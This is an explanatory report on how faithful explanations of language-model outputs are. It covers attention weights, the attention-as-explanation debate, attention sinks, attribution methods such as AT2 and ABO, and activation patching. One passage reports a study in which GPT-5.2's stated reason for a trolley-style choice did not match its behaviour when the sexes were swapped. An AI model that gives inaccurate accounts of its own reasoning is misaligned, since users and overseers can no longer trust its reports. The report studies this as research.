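# Faithfulness of explanations of language model outputs: internal analysis compared with output probabilities

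## How a language model picks a token, and what makes an explanation of it faithful

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. People who rely on a model's answers often want to know why it gave one answer and not another, and researchers have developed two broad kinds of explanation. An internal account explains the answer by what happened inside the network. It uses the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that the network's parts compute at each token position, and its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token counts when the network combines information from them. An output-distribution account explains the answer by the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens or whole responses, without examining the inside of the network.

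Explanations based on internal analysis and those based on output probabilities can both be wrong about the model while sounding right to a reader. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Whether it is faithful depends partly on which part of the process of picking a token it describes.

### One generation step

The software first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

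Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that every position has a running vector (the literature calls it the residual stream) in which the output of all the layers accumulates. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the final vector as a plain sum. With $h_0$ for the vector that the model first looked up, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the attention and MLP updates of layer $\ell$, the running vector after the last of $L$ layers is

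$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right).$$

Much of the research on model internals starts from this equation because it lets a researcher ask how much any one component contributed. The sum records what each component added in one run of the model, but a researcher can't tell from it what the model would have done without a given component. Each update depends on what the running vector held when the component read it, so removing an early term would change the later ones as well.

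To choose a token, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes each logit by multiplying the final vector by a column of numbers that it learned for that token during training. Most models rescale the final vector just before this multiplication, a step called layer normalisation, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its output formula. The rescaling only slightly complicates the breakdown of a logit into contributions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, treat it as roughly a common factor that reweights all the contributions for a given input.

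The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random, usually with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities first. The model appends the chosen token to the text and goes through the whole step again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

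Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes the computation of the next-token distribution as a deterministic function of the tokens so far. Randomness enters only when the decoding rule draws a token from that distribution.

### A yes/no question

Suppose that a prompt reads: "The museum is open every day except Tuesday. Entry is free for children. Is the museum open on Monday? Answer YES or NO." Suppose also that the model gives the token YES a logit of 3 and the token NO a logit of 1, and that every other token scores so low that its share is negligible. Then

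$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} = \frac{20.09}{22.80} \approx 0.88,$$

and NO gets the remaining 0.12. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^3$ gives $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, in which only the difference between the two logits appears. That difference is the margin, here 2. Logits of 10 and 8 would have given the same 0.88, and a component that added 5 to both logits would have changed nothing.

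The running vector is a sum, so the margin is too, and a researcher can split the margin of 2 into parts. In an invented example, the attention updates might contribute 2.4 in favour of YES, the MLP updates 0.5 in favour of NO, and the initial vector 0.1 in favour of YES. An internal explanation of the answer usually accounts for a margin like this one.

If the decoding rule draws at random, it will draw NO about one time in eight. The activations before the draw are the same whether it draws YES or NO, so no internal account of this step can explain why NO came out instead of YES. An internal account can explain why NO had a probability of 0.12, and the random draw explains the rest.

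### The token, the answer and the response

A model's "decision" can mean three things, and an explanation of one may not apply to another. In the narrowest sense, it is the choice of a single token, as in the museum example. In a wider sense, it is the final answer, which may come after several hundred tokens of written reasoning. In the widest sense, it is the whole response, including its wording, order and omissions.

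For a model that reasons before it answers, Krishnamurthy splits the output into a reasoning text $r$ and an answer $a$. The probability of a final answer to a prompt $x$ is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

The probability at the answer token is only the last factor, for the one reasoning text that the model wrote, and it can be far from the sum over all reasoning texts. Suppose six in ten reasoning texts about the museum conclude that it is open, after which YES has a probability of 0.99. The other four misread the sentence about Tuesday, after which YES has a probability of 0.02. Over many runs the model answers YES about 60 per cent of the time, but the probability of YES at the answer token is always either 0.99 or 0.02, because it depends on the conclusion that the reasoning has already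 reached.

Krishnamurthy describes a model that answers immediately, without written reasoning, as sampling from this same sum. This looks like an idealisation, because such a model computes its distribution from the prompt alone, and nothing in the generation loop forces that distribution to match how often the model would reach each answer by reasoning.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The same assertion can also be worded in thousands of ways, each with its own small probability, so a low probability for one response does not mean that the model gives a low probability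 to what the response asserts.

Most internal accounts explain a single token. Barez and colleagues note that current methods for finding circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers claim carry out one behaviour, mostly trace the computation behind one token. They also note that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse this way. This limitation doesn't matter for the museum question, because the answer is one token long and comes straight after the prompt. If a model has written two pages of reasoning before it answers, an account of the answer token may describe little more than how the model copied a conclusion it had already reached.

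### Faithful and plausible

The standard source for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 opinion paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An interpretation can have either property without the other. One of their examples is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's predictions. Its justifications will probably read well, but nothing in its training requires them to reflect how the model made those predictions.

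*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to distinguish faithful explanations from convincing ones. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. If people were instead asked which words they would have relied on, and then given their own answers as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing even though it contained no information about the model.

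Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is no evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false report of what the model used. Lyu and colleagues add that an absurd-looking explanation, such as one that gives most of the weight to "the" and "a", may be unfaithful, or it may faithfully report that the model relies on such words.

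Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so someone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it is wrong. They called for degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed formal definition, only a collection of tests that often give conflicting results. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), keeps the two notions, adds a third for whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal, and concludes that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every use. The definition has held up, but in practice "faithful" means "passed a particular test", so the choice of test matters.

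### Testing by intervention and by prediction

The more direct test is to change what the explanation picks out and see whether the output changes. For explanations that pick out parts of the prompt, researchers usually delete those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when one removes the parts the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how well the output is preserved when one keeps only those parts. If an explanation attributes the museum answer to the sentence about opening days, deleting that sentence should make YES less likely. Suppose deleting it lowers the margin from 2 to 0.2, and so the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.55, while deleting the sentence about children lowers the probability only to 0.87. Both results support the explanation. For explanations that pick out internal components, researchers apply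 the same logic to activations.

Such tests rest on assumptions that can fail. Jacovi and Goldberg single out the assumption that the parts of the prompt contribute independently. If the prompt had given the opening days twice, deleting either sentence might have left the probability at 0.88, and a careless reader would conclude that the model used neither. Lyu and colleagues also warn that deletion can leave unnatural text. The probability may then drop because the prompt no longer resembles the training data, even if the missing words were unimportant.

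The alternative is to ask whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have turned this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar case that differs in at most two features and has to guess what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

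$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc for the predictor's accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.30. A score of zero means the explanations didn't change accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

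Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations gave the predictors some information about every model but left most of their errors in place. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

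In that experiment, the models wrote explanations of their own reasons. This is a third kind of explanation. This report compares the other two, the internal account and the output-distribution account, but the prediction test applies to all three.

Lyu and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well on a prediction test by giving the answer away, or even by consisting only of the answer. Mayne and colleagues prevent the crudest version of this by showing the predictor the original answer in both conditions and asking about a different case. A deeper limit is that the test covers only inputs and outputs, and two models can agree on all of these while working differently inside. Some tests in the literature rely on the opposite assumption, that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing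 it. Lyu and colleagues reject it by comparing models to sorting programs, which can return identical lists by quite different procedures, and this seems decisive. For example, "It answers YES for every day but Tuesday" would predict the museum answers perfectly, both for a model that read the sentence in the prompt and for one that had memorised the museum's opening hours in training.

An intervention can distinguish these two models, because deleting the sentence affects only the one that uses it. But an intervention on one prompt shows what mattered on that prompt, and the result may not hold for other prompts. The two tests check different claims, so an explanation can pass either one and fail the other.

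### Which question the explanation answers

Barez and colleagues distinguish between asking what a model outputs, which inputs mattered, and how the model computed the output from those inputs. In the museum example, the three questions are what else the model might have said, which parts of the prompt mattered, and which internal steps produced the distribution.

The deletion experiment shows that the sentence on opening days raised the probability of YES from 0.55 to 0.88. This is a faithful account of what mattered in the prompt, but it doesn't show the model's internal steps. The result would be the same whether the model computed the answer in its early layers or its late ones, by one route or by several.

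An internal account might be that certain attention heads carried information about "Tuesday" to the last position, a later MLP registered that Monday is a different day, and these components together supplied 1.6 of the margin of 2. The account is faithful to the steps if interventions on those components confirm it. Interventions are necessary because finding information about Tuesday in the activations would not show that the model used it. Lyu and colleagues stress that models also encode things they do not use, and experiments have found tense and number encoded in models whose task did not depend on either.

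Even a well-tested account of why YES beat NO does not show which token the model was most likely to output. Suppose that the token "Yes" had a logit of 4 instead of being negligible. The margin between YES and NO would still be 2, and the internal account of that margin would still hold. But the probability of YES would now be $e^3/(e^3 + e^1 + e^4)$, or about 0.26, and the most likely output would be "Yes".

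The full distribution shows what else the model might have said next. It is a faithful report of those alternatives because its probabilities are exactly the ones the model computed at that position, after that text. But it doesn't explain why the model favoured one token over another. A probability of 0.88 for YES is compatible with a model that used the sentence on opening days, one that recalled the museum from training, and one that favours YES whatever the question. The high probability therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the sentence.

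## Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights are the easiest part of a model's internals to show to a reader. Every earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Software can shade the words of the prompt by weight, which can suggest what the model relied on. Whether the shading is faithful depends on what the model multiplies each weight by and what later layers do with the result.

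### What a weight measures

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the running vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position $t$, the head compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights:

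$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $o_t$ is the head's mixture of values. The model multiplies this mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the running vector. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write the attention operation in matrix form as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the attention weights are only the softmax factor.

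A weight is therefore the share of one token's value vector in one head's mixture. It leaves out the value vector itself. Suppose that a head in the last layer processes the museum question and gives a weight of 0.9 to a full stop and 0.1 to "Tuesday". Suppose also that the value vector of the full stop, at full weight, would add 0.1 to the margin between YES and NO, while that of "Tuesday" would add 5. The contributions are

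$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

"Tuesday" accounts for about 85 per cent of what this head adds to the margin, but a heat map of the attention weights would show the full stop as dark and "Tuesday" as pale.

The effect of a value vector can also be negative. If the full stop's effect were −0.1, it would lower the margin by 0.09 with the same attention weight. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish tokens that pushed the model towards YES from tokens that pushed it towards NO. They also stay the same whichever pair of answers is compared, so the same weights would have to explain both why the model preferred YES to NO and why it preferred YES to "Yes".

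Two further omissions matter in a large model. First, the vector at the position of "Tuesday" represents only that word before the first layer. After that layer it also contains information from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position in layer 20 doesn't apply to "Tuesday" alone. Second, a model has many heads. Even Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards, has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 sets of weights for every token it writes. Researchers often average them, which treats every head as equally important to the answer.

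Eggen and colleagues also cite a proof that attention weights can't be Shapley values. Shapley values are a standard way to divide a result among its inputs, by averaging what each input adds across all combinations of the others. The proof doesn't settle whether attention weights are still useful as a rough guide.

### The 2019 debate

Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain a model's output using models much simpler than today's. These were mostly text classifiers in which a recurrent network, typically a BiLSTM that reads the text in both directions, produced one vector per word. A single attention layer combined these vectors into one, and a final layer used the combined vector to predict a label. Attention was more likely to explain the output in these classifiers than in a language model, because there was only one set of attention weights to interpret and very little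 computation between the combined vector and the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights were faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested the first expectation by comparing attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used datasets for classification, question answering and inference between sentences. For the BiLSTM models, the average rank correlation with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better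 than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise in those two measures can't fully explain the low correlations.

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006.

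That last figure understates the change in the margin. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about −4.6, and moving the output by 0.006 in either direction takes a change in the margin of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A change of that size is easier to see when the model is less certain. For the museum question, lowering the margin from 2 to 1.5 lowers the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.82. Jain and Wallace measured changes in the output distribution, which hardly moves when the model is nearly certain, so some of their "equivalent" predictions may hide real differences in the margin. This weakens the claim that the weights had no effect, but it doesn't make the heat map a faithful explanation, since the model still gave the same label with the emphasis on a different word.

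Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They examined only whether the weights ranked the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. For 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents on four datasets, neither zeroing the highest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision. When only one of the two changed it, it was usually zeroing the highest weight.

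They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than a random order but worse than a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention for more than half of the test documents. The gradient may do better because it includes the effect of the value vector, which the attention weight omits. In the worked example, if a head's weights are treated as free to vary, the gradient of the margin is 5 with respect to the weight on "Tuesday" and 0.1 with respect to the weight on the full stop.

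Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. However, their single-item test can miss an item's importance when other items carry the same information. For example, several sentences of a question may each reveal that its topic is sport, so removing the attention weight on one of them may not change the model's prediction, even if the model used that sentence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They made two main objections. The first was that an explanation need not be the only one, so other weights that lead to the same prediction do not refute an account based on the weights the model used. The second was that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and had built a separate alternative for every text. A trained model derives its weights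 from the same vectors it mixes, and perhaps no model would produce the alternatives the search found.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed four tests. The first compared trained attention with uniform weights to see whether a task needed attention. The second trained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied between runs. The third froze the weights from a trained model and gave them to a simpler model to see whether they carried useful information about the words. The fourth trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Such adversarial models existed for some tasks, but their weights did poorly on the third test, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the task that the substitutes had not.

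Later researchers found limits to the trained adversary too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a model trained to repeat another's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to use the same patterns in the data, which limits its search for different weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the procedure to question answering and sentence inference, but it did not produce different weights. Attention may be more closely tied to the prediction in these tasks, or the training procedure may just be weak.

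Both sides had a point, because they were using different standards. In any one run, the model used one set of weights, and reporting them is accurate even if others would have led to the same label. But a reader who sees "waste" highlighted will usually conclude that the model had to emphasize that word to reach its negative verdict, and Jain and Wallace showed that it did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended the accuracy of reporting the weights, but their reply did little to weaken the case against the reader's conclusion.

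Jain and Wallace's most useful result for later models, though it got less notice, came from simple encoders that process each word separately, so that the vector for "waste" contains information about "waste" alone. In these encoders, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention was a much better guide when each vector represented only its own word. In a BiLSTM, the vector for "was" also carries information from "waste", so moving attention from one to the other may change the output little.

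The 2019 results on classifiers don't transfer directly to large language models. Information mixes across dozens of layers in a large language model, which should make raw attention weights a less reliable guide to which words mattered. The residual stream also carries information past every head, and the MLPs add their own contributions. But the model has hundreds of heads instead of one attention layer, and some may track relevant words closely even if the average does not. The classifiers also chose among a handful of labels, where much evidence points to the same label, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The 2019 experiments are good grounds for distrusting an attention heat map, but they didn't measure how often one is wrong for a current model.

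### Attention sinks

Since then, attention sinks have become a much better known problem with raw weights. These are the first few tokens of the text, on which many heads in language models put a large share of their attention, whatever the tokens are. The usual explanation is that the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. If the value vector at the first token is close to zero, a head with a weight of 0.9 there contributes almost nothing at this step, but a heat map would show that token as the main reason for the answer.

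Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured an attention sink by accident. They measured average attention to tokens at increasing distances and found that it fell steeply, then levelled off. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average weight dropped from 0.018 at 5 tokens to 0.0015 at 80. It jumped back to 0.016 at exactly 100 tokens because their sampling had lined up that distance with the first token of the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the weight at 100 tokens was more than three and a half times the weight at 5. They excluded the data point at 100, but someone who didn't know about sinks could have reported a special role for words 100 tokens back.

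### Adding the value vectors

The worked example suggests correcting each weight by multiplying it by the value vector's effect on the margin. Ferrando and colleagues developed this into a full method in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. They start from the sum that makes up the final running vector and split each attention update into one piece per token. Each piece includes the weight, the value and output matrices, and the rescaling from layer normalisation. Multiplying the piece by the learned column for a candidate word gives how much that token raised or lowered the word's logit in that layer. Subtracting the same quantity for a rival word gives the token's contribution to the margin.

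This still credits positions, which hold mixtures of words. The method therefore estimates how much of each intermediate vector came from each original token. In their illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6.$$

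Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "A report about the Impressionists has", where the model must choose between "has" and "have". GPT-2 Small scored "has" 3.1 higher than "have", and the method traced this difference to "report", the noun that determines the verb's form. Erasing words one at a time and two gradient methods did not identify "report" and disagreed with one another. Across sets of grammatical test sentences, the value-based scores consistently ranked the grammatically decisive word higher than these alternatives did. Tracking the mixture helped most when that word was far from the verb.

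These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The rules of grammar determine which word should decide between "has" and "have", but a model might get the answer right some other way. A method that always highlighted the grammatical subject would score well however the model worked. The model's mistakes provide somewhat better evidence. When the larger GPT-2 XL ranked the ungrammatical word higher, the contributions from the words that should have decided the answer followed a different distribution, which a method that always highlighted the subject could not have shown. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that a marginal contribution from those words makes failure much more likely.

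The method is also incomplete by design. It divides the attention updates among the input tokens but lists the MLP updates separately, without tracing them to particular tokens. Because it takes the attention weights as given, it can't explain why a head attended to "report".

A fix that needs less computation is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. Eggen and colleagues build their attributions from this product. For a head whose output goes straight to the logits, it gives the same 0.09 and 0.5 as in the worked example. The version they adopt sets negative gradients to zero, so it includes only contributions that raise the answer's logit.

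### Changing attention on purpose

If attention to a token matters, increasing it should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya tested this for function words, a category in which they include articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They had seen signs that these words help models to carry context across a clause. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all layers and heads:

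$$\alpha'_{t,j} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_j\right), \qquad B_j = \delta \text{ for function words, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\delta = 2$, the strongest setting, the average attention to function words at a distance of 5 tokens rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The models' behaviour didn't improve consistently. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, then lost 0.3 points on average at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

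Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter mainly because of the information their vectors have accumulated, and less because of how much attention they receive afterwards. The worked example allows for this, because extra weight on a value vector that does little for the margin changes little. But the experiment gives the conclusion only limited support. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and had no training to follow instructions, and both Llama results rest on two random seeds. The largest harm to Llama-3.2-3B appeared at $\delta = 0.1$, the weakest non-zero setting, which looks more like noise than an effect of attention.

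They also checked that attention had moved, but only at a distance of 5 tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They acknowledge that attention sinks could have absorbed the change at the longer distances. This is a serious worry because the measured increase was at most 24 per cent, even though adding 2 to a score multiplies a word's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

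A second experiment in the same paper supports attention as an explanation more than Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. The models read four sentences about invented people and had to rank the right name above the other three. With the relevant sentence 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention falls off more steeply with distance in Llama-3.2-1B, so one would expect it to do worse, as it did, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. However, both models improved as the distance grew, from about 36 per cent at 10 tokens, even though their attention fell, and this does count against attention. This evidence is also uncertain, because changing the distance changed the spacing between the four sentences.

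In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied almost the same intervention to different words and got a clear effect. They hid three contradictory passwords in a long text and asked the model for the password. It favoured the first. When they gradually added a bias to the attention scores of the message containing the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14 to about 40 per cent, and the model's answer switched to it. Here, the extra weight went to tokens whose vectors contained a possible answer. Together, the two experiments suggest that redirecting attention can control an output when the newly favoured tokens carry relevant information, and that whether they do can't be determined from the weight alone.

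### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, kept the raw weights but stopped treating all heads alike. Their method, called AT2, gives each head a coefficient. The score of a word or sentence $s$ is the sum over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$ of the attention to it, multiplied by the head's coefficient:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s).$$

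To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random half of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They chose the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes. The fitting requires about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

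The evaluation of AT2 used further deletions. It measured how far the log-probability of the response dropped after the five highest-scoring parts of the input were removed, and how well the summed scores predicted the effects of random deletions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as methods that run at least 32 fresh deletions for every response. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which averaged attention did poorly. When asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to words related to the answer, while averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

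Attention weights thus contain information about which parts of a prompt matter, once deletion experiments have shown which heads are reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by calibrating this internal signal against output probabilities. Their method estimates the effect of removing text from the prompt, but it doesn't show the steps by which the model used that text. It also can't correct an error within a head. In the worked example, the same coefficient would multiply both 0.9 and 0.1, so the full stop would still outrank "Tuesday" unless other heads compensated.

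### Optimising a bias for each token

Zhang and colleagues turned their password intervention into an attribution method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It adds a separate bias $b_i$ to the attention scores of each input token, shared by all heads and layers, and adjusts the biases to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, b) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(b_i),$$

where $y$ is the output token to explain, $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the output more likely. The second, with a strength set by $\lambda$, penalises large biases, so that only tokens that help should keep one. The final biases are the importance scores.

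One test of ABO used long prompts containing a single hidden password and measured what share of the total score fell on the instructions, the password message and the question. With 1,000 tokens of context in Llama-2-7B, the share was 42 per cent for ABO, 21 per cent for AT2 and 7.5 per cent for a method that scored all tokens equally. With 4,000 tokens, the shares were 19, 7 and 2 per cent. Even ABO, the best of the three, put most of its score on text unrelated to the password. AT2's score on unrelated text fell largely on common function words and punctuation.

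This measure is hard on any method that gives thousands of irrelevant tokens a tiny score each, even if it ranks the relevant ones first. It also rests on the assumption that the filler text had no influence on the answer, which the design makes likely but does not prove. A deletion test avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether the model still answered correctly from the rest. For Qwen3-14B, the accuracy in per cent was:

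| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient size | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 97% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

Equal scoring does far worse than the other three methods even with half the tokens removed. Those three hardly differ at that point, but ABO does clearly better once most of the prompt is removed. The lower rows are harder to interpret because the task was multiple choice, so an accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, and the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Part of ABO's lead may come from preserving enough of the question for the model to respond at all.

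A more basic reason to be careful with ABO is that its optimisation finds tokens that would make the output more likely if the model attended to them more, and these may differ from the tokens that the model used. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model got a problem about a dance class wrong because it took 25 per cent of all the students instead of 25 per cent of the remaining ones. Adding a bias to "remaining" corrected the answer from 55 to 60 per cent. The bias worked because the model had given the word too little weight. Zhang and colleagues report the same success on 45 of 50 problems, which they had selected because the model had overlooked something, and they chose the words to boost by hand. So a large effect from boosting a word is compatible with the model not having used it in the original run.

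### When attention is faithful

Attention weights are always an accurate measure of how much one head drew from each position when computing its output at a given position. The claim that a particular word produced the answer is faithful only if three more conditions hold. First, the vector at the word's position must still mainly represent that word, as in the first layers or in Jain and Wallace's simple encoders, or the researcher must track how it mixed with others. Second, the explanation must include the value vector and its effect on the margin, including the sign. Third, the head's contribution must have mattered to the output, which researchers can establish only by changing that contribution and checking whether the margin moves as predicted.

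The weaker claim that a passage mattered, by whatever route, doesn't require tracing the values. Learned head weights can support it if deletions confirm them for the same model and similar prompts. The weights have to be calibrated again for each model, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which layers held the useful heads. These heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama-3.1-8B. A plain average over all heads has no such calibration. In earlier experiments that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, it came close to deletion-based methods for some models but was very inaccurate for others, and a reader can't tell from the heat map which is the case.

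## Removing and swapping activations to find what caused an output

To find out what a model would have answered without a particular attention head, researchers have to run the model with that head's activation changed. In an ablation, they remove a component's activation or replace it with a neutral one, such as its average over many prompts. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation that the same component computed on a different prompt.

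### Three runs of the model

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as a comparison of three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt and the researcher stores its activations. For the museum question, this is the original prompt, and the model favours YES. In the corrupted run, the model reads a prompt that differs in one important respect, such as "The museum is open every day except Monday", and now favours NO. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. Later components then use the stored value.

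Suppose that the margin between YES and NO is 2 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. Researchers usually report the share of the gap that the patch closed:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0 - (-3)}{2 - (-3)} = 0.6.$$

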